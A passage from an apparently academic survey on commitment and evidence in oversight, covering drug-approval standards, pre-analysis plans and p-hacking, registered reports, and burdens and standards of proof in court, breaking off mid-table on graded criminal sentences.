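All these rules require the regulator to commit to them. In the example with a $10 million trial and a $1 billion prize, suppose the regulator announces a 1 per cent test, companies with useless drugs stay out, and drugs that work pass 80 per cent of the time. Every drug in a trial then works, including the 20 per cent that fail the test. A regulator that understands this will want to approve the failures too. But if companies expect this, those with useless drugs will start running trials.

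If the regulator has discretion, companies keep testing more useless drugs until a result just good enough for approval leaves the regulator undecided. If the two errors are equally harmful and trial results follow the usual bell curve, this happens when companies test about 1,050 useless drugs for every 100 that work. The regulator then approves 80 working drugs and about 10 useless ones, and companies spend $10.5 billion testing the useless drugs. By binding itself to the 1 per cent test, the regulator can approve the same 80 working drugs and no useless ones.

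In the drug example, the regulator has to commit in order to use the cost of a trial to keep useless drugs out. This is consistent with the earlier result that commitment has no value in yes-or-no decisions. *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends that result to a sender who has to search for evidence and cannot be sure what she will find, but that sender cares only about the decision, and searching costs her nothing.

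Commitment can also be valuable because the sender can influence what there is to find. *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) studies a sender who starts out knowing no more than the overseer. After the overseer announces a rule, the sender secretly chooses a project or a line of research, pays for it, and can then prove the result. Preusser shows that without commitment, the overseer typically does no better than it would by deciding without evidence.

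To see why, suppose that half of all drugs work. As with the aircraft regulator in the previous section, the regulator gains 1 from approving a drug that works and loses 2 from approving one that doesn't, so it needs a probability of at least 2/3 that a drug works. Like the prosecutor in the first section, the company does best with research that often produces just enough evidence for approval. It can design research that leaves three-quarters of drugs with exactly a 2/3 probability of working and shows that the rest are useless. The regulator approves the three-quarters and gains nothing on average, just as if it had refused every drug.

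If the regulator instead commits to approving only drugs that work with probability at least 0.9, and research is cheap, the company will aim for 0.9. It then gets approval for 5/9 of drugs, and the regulator gains 5/9 × (0.9 − 2 × 0.1), or about 0.39 per drug. The rule works only if the regulator would refuse a drug that works with probability 0.8, even though it would rather approve it.

The best rule may also accept some proposals that the overseer ought to refuse. In one of Preusser's applications, a funding agency decides whether to pay for a regional government's project. Suppose a safe version of the project would cost the agency 0.1 more than it is worth. A risky version is equally likely to gain the agency 1 or lose it 0.2, but developing that version costs the government 60 per cent of what approval is worth to it. If the agency funds only successes, the government has a 50 per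 cent chance of approval, which is too low to justify the development cost. If the agency also promises to fund a quarter of the failures, the chance rises to 62.5 per cent and the government develops the risky version. The agency gains 0.475 on average, but once the government has paid for development, the agency would prefer to refuse every failure.

In court, the same logic could require a judge to reward the prosecutor for investigating by convicting some defendants who are probably innocent. Preusser calls that level of commitment unrealistic and recommends other instruments. A drug regulator would also find it hard to approve a drug that had just failed its trial, but a government could subsidize the research instead.

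### Approval over time

A company can decide after each trial whether to go on testing a drug. Within a late-stage trial, however, it usually cannot see how the drug compares with the control until the end. An independent committee looks at the interim results and follows stopping rules fixed in advance. These precautions matter because each extra look is another chance for a useless drug to pass by luck. If a company could apply a one-sided 0.025 test after each of ten equal groups of patients, and stop at the first success, a useless drug would pass nearly 10 per cent of the time. With e-values, the company can multiply the results from successive groups and stop whenever it likes. If the drug is useless, the product still has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100.

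Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a company that pays for research as it goes and can give up at any time. The company and the regulator both see the results. If the regulator cannot commit to an approval standard in advance and the company controls when research ends, the company applies as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to approve.

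Suppose again that half of all drugs work and the regulator breaks even at 2/3. Testing a drug until everyone is 90 per cent sure either way costs, on average, 44 per cent of what approval is worth. The company and the regulator would then fare as follows under different standards:

| Probability of working needed for approval | Company gives up when the probability falls to | Working drugs lost | Useless drugs approved | Regulator's average gain |
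|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.14 | 9% | 46% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 35% | 7% | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 52% | 3% | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | Never starts | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A higher standard leads the company to give up sooner, because approval requires stronger evidence. The best fixed standard is about 0.9, but a regulator without commitment gets the result in the first row. A regulator that could keep asking for more research would have the opposite problem. Since the company pays, the regulator would always want more results, and a company that expected endless requests would never start. Commitment then helps by letting the regulator promise to stop asking.

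McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that the best rule lowers the standard when early results are bad and the company is about to give up, instead of keeping it fixed. This encourages the company to keep testing. In the example, a company facing a standard of 0.9 gives up when its drug still has a 27 per cent chance of working. If the regulator lowers the standard to 0.8 at that point, the company continues until the chance falls to 20 per cent, and the regulator's average gain rises from 0.25 to about 0.29. Oddly, drugs that start badly then face a lower standard than the others.

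The overseer can also leave the sender uncertain about how much evidence it will demand. Honryo (2012), in *Essays on Communication in Game Theory*, studies an entrepreneur who shows an investor one piece of evidence at a time, at a cost. The investor's best rule is to accept at each stage with the highest probability that still deters entrepreneurs with bad projects from trying. This can leave both sides better off than under discretion. A fixed quota of evidence beats discretion when showing evidence costs little, but it can do worse when the cost is high. An entrepreneur who knows the total cost in advance will not spend more than the investment is worth to him, whereas under discretion he sometimes ends up doing so.

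### Good drugs that nobody tests

The main objection to strict rules is that they also keep out good drugs. Some of these fail by bad luck, and companies never test others because the market is too small to justify the cost. *Changing What We Ask Of The FDA* (Rangan, 2026) reports that only about 5 per cent of the roughly 10,000 known rare diseases have an FDA-approved treatment. It proposes that the agency check only safety for drugs sold on the private market.

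It is hard to tell how many good drugs the standard has kept from patients. Rare diseases may lack treatments for other reasons, either because nobody understands the diseases or because they have too few patients to repay any research. Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and attributed most of the decline to the law. But the law was supposed to keep useless drugs off the market, so a count of missing drugs does not show how many would have worked.

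Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated the best significance level given the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, their estimate of the best one-sided level was between about 24 and 28 per cent, roughly ten times the usual 2.5 per cent. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. These estimates do not account for how companies would respond to the rule. At a 25 per cent level, a $10 million trial of a useless drug would be profitable on average whenever approval was worth more than $40 million.

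Tetenov's condition suggests a partial answer to the objection. The regulator can relax the test without attracting useless drugs when approval is worth little compared with the cost of a trial. That favors leniency for drugs with small markets, including many for rare diseases, and the FDA has been lenient with them since the 1990s. According to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), the FDA approved roughly 60 per cent of first-of-a-kind drugs over the past five years on the basis of a single study.

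A one-trial default would therefore mainly affect drugs for common diseases, as Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug center for more than 20 years, told the newspaper. These drugs tend to have the largest markets, so a company with a useless drug gains the most if its trial succeeds by chance. The trials may also be larger and more expensive, which partly offsets the incentive to take that chance, but the screening argument still supports dropping the second trial less strongly for common diseases than for rare ones.

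## Registered trials and analysis plans

In the drug examples, each trial produced one result. But a real trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and dozens of other outcomes. The researcher can analyze each one for men and women separately, after six months or a year, and with or without the patients who dropped out. If she sees the data before deciding what to report, she can try many analyses and report only the successful ones. This is called selective reporting, or *p-hacking* when the aim is a p-value below the usual threshold.

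A journal or agency can prevent much of this by accepting only results from tests the researcher named before she saw the data. *Pre-registration* means putting a dated description of a study in a public registry. A *pre-analysis plan* goes further and specifies which outcomes the researcher will test, how she will prepare the data and which statistical tests she will run.

### One named test or any of twenty

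Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests its effect on 20 outcomes at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A journal that accepts any success will therefore accept about 64 per cent of such trials, compared with 5 per cent if it accepts only success on an outcome named in advance. Selective reporting also weakens a significance level meant to deter companies from testing useless drugs. With 20 such tests to choose from, a 0.5 per cent level gives a useless drug about a 9.5 per cent chance of passing.

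The journal could instead let the researcher show any outcome but make each test stricter. At the 0.25 per cent level, a useless treatment succeeds on at least one of the 20 outcomes about 5 per cent of the time, the same as with one named test. But the journal then misses more real effects. The last column of the table shows what happens when the treatment affects just one outcome and a one-sided 5 per cent test of that outcome would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

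| What the journal accepts | Useless treatments accepted | Working treatments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any success at the 5% level | 64% | 92% |
| The named outcome at the 5% level, if the researcher named the right one | 5% | 80% |
| The named outcome at the 5% level, if she named a wrong one | 5% | 5% |
| Any success at the 0.25% level | 5% | 40% |

Naming one outcome works better than the stricter tests if the researcher has at least a 47 per cent chance of naming the right one. A plan therefore lets the journal benefit from what she knows about her subject, as long as she has to name the outcome before seeing the data.

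### Why the plan has to come first

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, model this situation in four steps:

1. The overseer commits to a rule that says how its decision will depend on the plan and the reported results.
2. The researcher writes a plan. She may already know something about which results she will be able to obtain and which effects are likely.
3. She sees the results and reports as many or as few as she likes. She can withhold results but not alter them.
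4. The overseer applies its rule.

As in the Dye model, the overseer cannot tell a withheld result from one that the researcher never had.

Kasy and Spiess prove that the overseer can achieve only decisions that meet two conditions. Given the plan and the data, reporting more results must never hurt the researcher, because otherwise she would leave some out. When she writes the plan, telling the truth about what she knows must be in her interest. Without a plan, the overseer cannot use her private knowledge, because once she has seen the data she will claim whatever knowledge suits the results. If she and the overseer wanted the same decision, she could tell it everything after seeing the data, and no plan would be necessary.

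The main example is an experiment that may take place at two sites. The overseer thinks site 1 has a 90 per cent chance of producing a result and site 2 a 50 per cent chance. Each result is an estimate of the same effect, with a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The overseer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of declaring an effect that doesn't exist. A single estimate must therefore exceed 1.645, and if there are two, their sum divided by √2 must exceed 1.645. The table compares four rules when there is no effect and when the true effect is 2.

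| Rule | Declares an effect when there is none | Declares an effect when it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the reported results as if they were all the results | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Consider only site 1 | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the researcher name the sites in advance, and require results from all of them | 4.8% | 72% |

The first rule leads to too many false declarations because a researcher with two results has three chances to succeed, using site 1, site 2 or both. Kasy and Spiess find that with ten possible results, researchers following this rule would declare a nonexistent effect nearly half the time.

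The last rule detects almost as many real effects and stays within the limit. A researcher who already knows which sites will produce results has no reason to misreport them in her plan. If she names a site that won't, she is sure to fail, and if she leaves out one that will, a real effect becomes harder to detect. But if she could write the plan after seeing the results, she would name whichever sites made the effect look largest, and the overseer would effectively be using the first rule again.

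For tests of a single hypothesis, Kasy and Spiess show that the overseer should let the researcher choose any test that would meet the 5 per cent limit if every result were available, and then assume the worst about any result she fails to report. This is hard on a researcher who loses a site through bad luck. In an example based on an experiment that paid people to press buttons, a researcher who is certain to get results for two payment schemes has a 52 per cent chance of success with the best plan. Her chance falls to 32 per cent if one result has a 50 per cent chance of being available and the other a 70 per cent chance.

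An editor who learns that a flood closed one of the named sites may want to make an exception. If he does, researchers with disappointing results will start finding reasons why a site failed. Kasy and Spiess assume that the overseer is committed to its rule, so their model shows what the plan adds when the rule is binding, but not how well an editor with discretion would do.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

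Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, identified 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Before publication, researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones on ClinicalTrials.gov, which requires them to name their main outcome.

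Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

However, all the later trials were registered, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder to show a benefit from a new treatment, and that the institute had become more involved in running trials. They ruled out a change in the use of placebos, since about 60 per cent of trials in both periods used one. They say their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

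The outcomes that trials measured also changed, but this probably doesn't explain the decline. Many of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Yet success also fell among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke or heart attack, from 7 of 14 in the earlier period to 1 of 21 in the later one. The later figure is low even for big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials in various fields significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome.

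### Journals that decide before the results

In a *registered report*, both the researcher and the journal commit themselves in advance. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

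The 96 per cent is suspicious even without the comparison. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed a 96 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. The gap between the two groups is harder to interpret. Researchers choose whether to write a registered report, and they may prefer one when they doubt the hypothesis, because the journal will publish the article even if the hypothesis fails. The format also stops both journals from rejecting negative results and researchers from hiding them. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the gap plausibly comes from a reduction in one or both kinds of selection.

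### Registration with and without a plan

Registration has spread quickly in experimental economics. According to the blog post *Mapping Open Science*, between 2017 and 2023 the number of papers with pre-registered experiments in 19 leading journals rose from 7 to 190 a year. Researchers' most common reasons for registering were to signal credibility and to satisfy journals. But the American Economic Association's registry requires few details, makes the analysis plan optional and doesn't check the plans it receives.

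Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomized trials in 15 economics journals. They checked whether more results were just significant at the 5 per cent level than just missed it. Chance alone should put roughly equal numbers on each side, so a surplus of just-significant results suggests that researchers or journals have selected for significance. The surplus was fairly small overall. The 83 pre-registered articles showed no less sign of selection than the others, but the 44 of them that also had an analysis plan showed less.

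Researchers who write plans may already be more careful, and Brodeur and colleagues could adjust only for observable characteristics, such as the researchers' experience and the journal. They warn that the association might not last if journals made plans compulsory. Their method also detects only results that narrowly pass the threshold for statistical significance, and it cannot distinguish selection by researchers from selection by journals.

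A vague registration plausibly does little, since it leaves the researcher free to choose her analysis later. A detailed plan also needs enforcement. In *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, Olken (2015) argues that plans greatly reduce this problem if researchers must also report every result they planned. But Franco and colleagues (2016), cited by Brodeur and colleagues, compared registered social science experiments with the resulting publications and found that about 70 per cent left out some of the outcomes measured.

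### Proof of when

A plan restricts a researcher only if she can prove that she wrote it before seeing the data. Brodeur and colleagues wrote a plan for their own study after collecting the test results but before coding which articles had plans, and they describe the study as exploratory because they cannot prove the order. A registry can show when a researcher filed her plan, but not whether she had already looked at the data. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as pre-registered if its authors registered it before the trial ended. Only 29 of the 83 articles met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began.

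Dates on the evidence itself also change what senders choose to show. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) studies a sender who, at a random time, obtains one piece of evidence about a condition that can change, and who decides when to reveal it. For example, suppose a restaurant's kitchen is either clean or dirty and switches every two years on average. A kitchen that passes an inspection is certainly clean that day, but has only a 68 per cent chance of being clean a year later.

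If inspection certificates are undated and diners assume they are new, a restaurant can save a passing certificate and present it later as new. The restaurant loses little by waiting while diners still think well of it. Kolb and Zhou show that a patient sender with a good initial reputation will hold back good evidence for this reason. Receivers allow for this, so even a new certificate will not fully convince them.

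With dated certificates, the restaurant gains nothing by waiting, so it shows a pass at once. The date can also make it willing to reveal a failure. If it failed three years ago, there is a 48 per cent chance that the kitchen is clean now, which may be higher than the chance diners would infer if the restaurant showed nothing. In Kolb and Zhou's model, the sender reveals bad evidence as soon as it is old enough that showing it no longer lowers the receiver's opinion. Without dates, the sender may wait much longer or never reveal the bad evidence.

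### Results nobody planned for

A researcher who follows her plan exactly may have to ignore the most interesting result in her data. For example, she might plan to test whether a drug prevents strokes and find that it doesn't, but that patients who took it had far fewer heart attacks. The planned analysis may also stop making sense if too many patients drop out. Planning for every possibility is impractical. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, mention a project whose researchers registered ten additional plans, totaling 368 pages, to study new outcomes after collecting more data.

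A researcher can deal with some surprises by planning how to respond to them. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019) notes that guidelines for clinical trials let the analysis depend on the data if the plan specifies how. For instance, a plan could require adjusting for age if the two groups' average ages differ by more than two years.

For other surprises, defenders of plans usually reply that researchers can report any analysis if they label it as unplanned. Many psychology journals expect such labels, but Brodeur and colleagues say that economics journals have no such norm. They also mention a proposal by Banerjee and colleagues (2020) that researchers publish a short report of the planned results alongside a paper that may depart from the plan.

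Readers who see a test labelled as unplanned know to be cautious, but not how cautious to be. Suppose the researcher loses the data on her planned outcome and would have switched to a second outcome whatever it showed. A useless treatment still passes the second test only 5 per cent of the time, so readers don't need to discount the result. But if she reports unplanned tests only when they succeed, readers need to know how many others she tried. Sarfati and Vilfort propose corrections for this kind of selection. When applied to a study of the economic effects of more sleep among the urban poor, their corrections ranged from zero to an economically significant amount, depending on why the researchers had departed from their plan.

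An overseer can also treat an unplanned success as a reason to run another trial. If the second trial must succeed on one outcome named in advance, a useless drug that had 20 chances to succeed in the first trial passes both only about 3 per cent of the time. The second trial costs money, and patients may have to wait years for a drug that works. An overseer more worried about rejecting a drug that works could reasonably accept a very strong unplanned result without a second trial, using a significance level strict enough to allow for all the analyses the researcher might have tried.

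## Burdens and standards of proof in court

Unlike an agency, which can ask for another study when it doubts a result, a court usually has to choose between two parties on the evidence they have brought, even when neither has brought much. The law therefore settles which side loses for lack of evidence, and how sure the court must be before the other side wins. Statutes and earlier judgments fix these rules before the parties decide what to show, and an appeal court can overturn the decision of a judge who ignores them. A court is thus an overseer bound by law to an acceptance rule, and it hears from two senders who want opposite decisions.

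A party with the *burden of production* must offer some evidence on a point or lose on that point. A party with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the court is still not convinced after hearing all the evidence. The *standard of proof* is how convinced the court has to be. For example, suppose a customer sues a shop after slipping on its floor. If she offers no evidence that the floor was wet, she has not met her burden of production, and the judge can end the case without sending it to a jury. If she says it was wet, the manager says it was dry, and the jury finds them equally believable, she has not met her burden of persuasion.

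American courts use three main standards. Only the first has an agreed meaning as a probability, and the other figures are common readings.

| Standard | Typical use | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil suits | More than 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | About 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | 90% to 95% or more |

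Kaplow (2012) notes in *Burden of Proof* that countries in the continental European tradition do not clearly separate the criminal standard of proof from the civil one.

### What the costs of error imply

The usual justification for these standards comes from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant is guilty, *C* the harm from convicting an innocent person and *A* the harm from acquitting a guilty one. Convicting does an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and acquitting does an expected harm of *pA*. The court should convict when the first is smaller, which means when

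*p* > *C* / (*A* + *C*).

If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The ratio of ten goes back to the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. American courts usually defend the preponderance standard on the grounds that the two errors are equally bad, which makes the threshold 1/2.

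Courts often add that the criminal standard is high because so much is at stake for the defendant. Kaplow objects that high stakes alone do not justify a high standard, because acquitting a guilty person is also worse when the crime is more serious. Doubling both *A* and *C* does not change the threshold.

The threshold also doesn't determine how many errors of each kind a court will make. If 100 defendants each have a 90 per cent chance of being guilty, a court with a threshold of 10/11 (about 91 per cent) acquits them all, and about 90 guilty people go free. If each has a 92 per cent chance, it convicts them all, and about eight innocent people go to prison.

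A more serious omission is that interested parties choose the evidence from which the court works out *p*. The prosecutor in the first section, who could design her investigation, got 60 per cent of defendants convicted when only 30 per cent were guilty. A stricter threshold of 10/11 would change the evidence she gathers. If she kept to her original investigation, the court would convict nobody, because each incriminated defendant would have only a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. Her best investigation would now incriminate the 30 guilty defendants in every hundred and 3 innocent ones.

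The standard of proof doesn't determine who should lose when neither side presents evidence. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, make this point with evidence such as a videotape that shows for certain whether the defendant was careless. Both sides have the tape and expect the plaintiff to win if nobody plays it, so a careful defendant will play it. If nobody does, the court can be sure the defendant was careless, whether its standard is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

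### Giving the burden to the side with cheaper evidence

In Hay and Spier's model, both sides know what the evidence shows and can present it at a cost. The side with the burden presents it only if it is favorable. The other side never does, because it would either lose by presenting the evidence or win without doing so. The right side therefore wins wherever the burden lies, and the only question is how much the parties spend. To keep that cost down, the court should give the plaintiff the burden if

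(probability of carelessness) × (plaintiff's cost) < (probability of care) × (defendant's cost).

Suppose that 10 of 100 defendants were careless, and that presenting the evidence costs a plaintiff $15,000 and a defendant $10,000. If plaintiffs have the burden of proof, they present evidence in the 10 cases where the defendant was careless and spend $150,000 in total. If defendants have it, they present evidence in the other 90 cases and spend $900,000. Most people comply with the law most of the time, so it is cheaper to make plaintiffs prove violations, which explains why they normally bear the burden even when evidence costs them more.

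What the court already knows can reverse this. Hay and Spier calculate that, with these costs, the defendant should have the burden only if the known facts are more than six times as likely after carelessness as after care. A surgical instrument left inside the patient would probably meet that test, but a failed operation rarely would, because careful surgeons have failures too.

Sobel had addressed the same question in 1985, in a paper on the disclosure of evidence subtitled "Who Should Bear the Burden of Proof?" Much of the economic work on the burden since then has focused on the parties' costs and gains from presenting evidence.

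### When the burden decides who wins

The burden of proof matters more when the parties have different evidence and may have none. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who must set compensation using whatever verifiable evidence the two sides submit. The arbitrator doesn't know how much either side knows, so unravelling fails, as it does in the Dye model. In Shin's analysis, the better-informed side should carry the heavier burden because it is more likely to have had evidence to submit.

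Suppose a warehouse returns goods damaged and their owner sues. The warehouse was careless in 50 of 100 such cases. A careful warehouse can prove its care 80 per cent of the time, using its own records and cameras. The owner has less evidence and can prove carelessness in only 30 per cent of the cases where it occurred. Presenting evidence costs a little, so neither side does it unless it could affect the result.

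| Out of 100 cases | Owner has the burden | Warehouse has the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Owner proves carelessness | 15 | 0 |
| Warehouse proves care | 0 | 40 |
| Neither side shows anything | 85 | 60 |
| Owner wins | 15 | 60 |
| Careless warehouses that win | 35 | 0 |
| Careful warehouses that lose | 0 | 10 |

Moving the burden to the warehouse reduces the number of wrong decisions from 35 to 10, but the errors now make careful warehouses pay instead of letting careless ones off. If the new kind of error is more than 3.5 times as bad as the old kind, the owner should keep the burden.

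Without a rule, a court could end up with either column. If everyone expects the owner to lose without proof, owners show their proof and warehouses don't bother. The warehouse was then careless in 35 of the 85 cases with no evidence, or 41 per cent, so a court applying the preponderance standard is right to find for it. If everyone expects the warehouse to lose without proof, it was careless in 50 of the 60 cases with no evidence, and the court is right to find for the owner. Hay and Spier observe that their model has two such equilibria, and that one can view a burden of proof rule as a way to choose between them. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about accidents. It finds that the preponderance standard can give people the right incentives to take care but also allows inefficient equilibria, and that telling courts where to place the burden helps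 the parties coordinate on a good one. Like the listener with five facts, a court here may need to announce its rule even if it doesn't need to bind itself.

A party's better information does not always justify giving it the burden of proof. If only 10 of the 100 warehouses were careless, courts would make 7 wrong decisions with the burden on the owner and 18 with the burden on the warehouse, because so many careful warehouses would lack proof.

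The burden also affects how much care warehouses take. When the warehouse has the burden, a careless one always loses and a careful one loses 20 per cent of the time, so care improves its chances by 80 percentage points. When the owner has the burden, care improves them by only 30 points. But if a careful warehouse could prove its care only 20 per cent of the time, giving it the burden would reduce the benefit of care to 20 points, since it would usually lose anyway. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, argues that, as in this last case, the burden generally has the greatest effect on the conduct in dispute when it is placed on the other party. The example of the warehouse with good records suggests that the answer depends on how reliably good conduct produces proof.

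### Presumptions

A *presumption* is a default decision about a single fact. The court treats the fact as true unless the other side produces evidence against it. Courts presume, for example, that a mailed letter arrived, that a person missing without explanation for seven years is dead, and that the maker of a will was sane.

Hay and Spier trace most presumptions to the two quantities in their cost rule. Letters nearly always arrive, so making every sender prove delivery would be wasteful. Other presumptions put the burden on the side with easier access to the evidence. If goods are damaged in a warehouse's care, courts presume that the warehouse was careless, as in the better column of the example. In the US Tax Court, a taxpayer who disputes the government's claim that he owes more tax generally has to prove the claim wrong, because he has better access to evidence about his own finances.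 A debtor who says he has paid must prove it, since he can produce a receipt more easily than the lender can prove he didn't pay. That rule also gives him a reason to ask for a receipt.

Some presumptions apply only after the party they favor has proved something. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without it. In American employment law, women who lost their jobs can start by showing that their employer treated similar men better. The employer then has the burden of producing a legitimate reason for the dismissals. If it does, the burden of production returns to the women, who have had the burden of persuasion throughout and must convince the court that the real reason was discrimination.

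The order in which a court hears the issues can also affect who should bear the burden of proof. Suppose a driver accused of negligence replies that the injured pedestrian was careless too. Before the court hears any evidence, either of them might have caused the accident. Evidence that the driver was negligent explains the accident and so makes it less likely that the pedestrian was also at fault. Hay and Spier suggest that this strengthens the case for making the driver prove the pedestrian's carelessness when courts consider the two issues in turn. They offer it as one possible reason why American courts have disagreed about who should bear this burden.

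### Setting the standard by its effects outside court

The threshold *C*/(*A* + *C*) is calculated for a fixed set of cases before the court. Kaplow argues that this is the wrong starting point for most of the law, because people decide how to act partly by predicting what courts will do. A lower standard deters some harmful acts, but it also *chills* some harmless ones, meaning that people avoid them for fear that a court will think them harmful. For instance, a doctor may turn away high-risk patients, or a company may avoid cutting its prices in case a court sees an illegal attempt to destroy a rival. Kaplow would lower the standard until the harm from further chilling equals the benefit from further deterrence.

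In his model, people weigh the benefit of an act against its expected penalty, which is the chance that the authorities notice the act, times the chance that the court then finds them liable, times the penalty. Suppose that a slightly lower standard of proof raises the expected penalty from 100 to 110 for a harmful act, and from 10 to 12 for a harmless one that looks similar. The law now deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the harmful act. If each harmful act does 300 of harm, society gains about 300 − 105 = 195 from each one deterred. The lower standard also deters harmless acts worth between 10 and 12 to the people who would have done them, and society loses about 11 from each. Lowering the standard is therefore worthwhile as long as it deters fewer than about 18 harmless acts for every harmful one. If the expected penalty for the harmful act had instead risen from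 275 to 285, society would gain only about 20 from each one deterred, and the limit would be about two.

None of this uses the probability that a particular defendant did the harmful act. That probability can fall when the law succeeds in deterring harm. Suppose a piece of evidence turns up in 10 per cent of harmful cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If courts hear 100 cases of each kind, 10 of the 15 defendants with this evidence against them did something harmful, so all 15 lose under the preponderance standard. If the law then deters most harmful acts, so that courts hear only 20 harmful cases but still 100 harmless ones, the proportion falls to 2 in 7, and the same evidence no longer meets the standard.

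Kaplow also points out that a stricter standard can lead to more mistaken findings of liability. Suppose it cuts the share of harmless defendants found liable from 5 to 4 per cent, but people become less cautious as a result, and the number of harmless defendants in court rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Mistaken findings then rise from 50 to 60.

Kaplow argues that decisions about future conduct, such as drug approval and licensing, call for a different rule, closer to the error-cost threshold. In these cases the decision-maker can weigh the benefits and harms of each outcome directly, much as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. But the rule also influences whether a company runs a trial, so a drug regulator has to consider deterrence too.

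A judge would often want to break a rule like Kaplow's. The harmful act is over by the time of the trial, and there may be a 2 in 7 chance that the defendant did it. If such acts are very harmful and easy to deter, the best standard may still require the judge to find the defendant liable. A judge who considers only the case in front of him will refuse, just as a drug regulator is tempted to approve a drug that narrowly failed, so the rule works only if the law binds the judge to it.

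This also leads to the main moral objection. Many people think it wrong to penalize someone who is probably innocent in order to influence others, and some legal scholars regard the effects on other people's behavior as irrelevant to what the parties are entitled to. Kaplow replies that the crimes a strict standard fails to deter also have innocent victims. He quotes the French mathematician Laplace, who asked two centuries ago whether citizens had more to fear from the errors of the courts or from the crimes that acquittals would encourage.

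Another objection is that nobody has the figures. Kaplow accepts that they are hard to get but argues that applying the preponderance standard literally requires nearly as much information, because courts must know how many harmful and harmless cases reach them.

Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reply that courts don't take it literally and shouldn't. They say jurors compare the two sides' stories and choose the one that better explains the evidence. They argue that this suits how people naturally reason and fits the rest of the law better than Kaplow's proposal does. It also avoids some puzzles. Suppose a plaintiff must prove two independent facts, and each is 70 per cent likely. She has proved each by a preponderance, but the probability that both are true is only 49 per cent. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, resolves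 this puzzle by treating the standard as a ratio between competing accounts. The plaintiff's account has a probability of 49 per cent, and the most likely alternatives, that only the first fact is false or that only the second is, have a probability of 21 per cent each, so she wins.

If Allen and Stein are right about how jurors reason, lawmakers cannot adjust the standard of proof as finely as Kaplow's model requires. But jurors who compare stories still produce verdicts, and people outside court respond to those verdicts. Kaplow's question about the effects of a stricter or looser rule therefore still applies, even if the rule does not set a numerical threshold.

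### Whether two verdicts are enough

A criminal court normally has two verdicts, and an acquitted defendant goes free however strong the remaining suspicion. (Scottish juries long had a third verdict, "not proven", but it carried no punishment either.) A court that is 85 per cent sure of guilt therefore treats the defendant the same as one that is 5 per cent sure, which seems to waste information. *Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2016) shows that a third verdict, which separates convicted defendants by how much doubt remains, can improve on two without increasing wrongful convictions or the temptation to commit crimes. But the paper also shows that two verdicts combined with a well-chosen plea bargain do better than any number of verdicts without one.

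Their later paper, *Judicial Mechanism Design* (2021), explains why. Suppose the longest permitted sentence is ten years, defendants care only about their average sentence, and the evidence at trial turns out as follows:

| Evidence at trial | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Graded sentence | All-or-nothing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 80% | 0 years | 0 years |
| Medium | 30% | 17% | 4 years | 0 years |
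| Strong | 60% | 3% | 8 years | 10 years |
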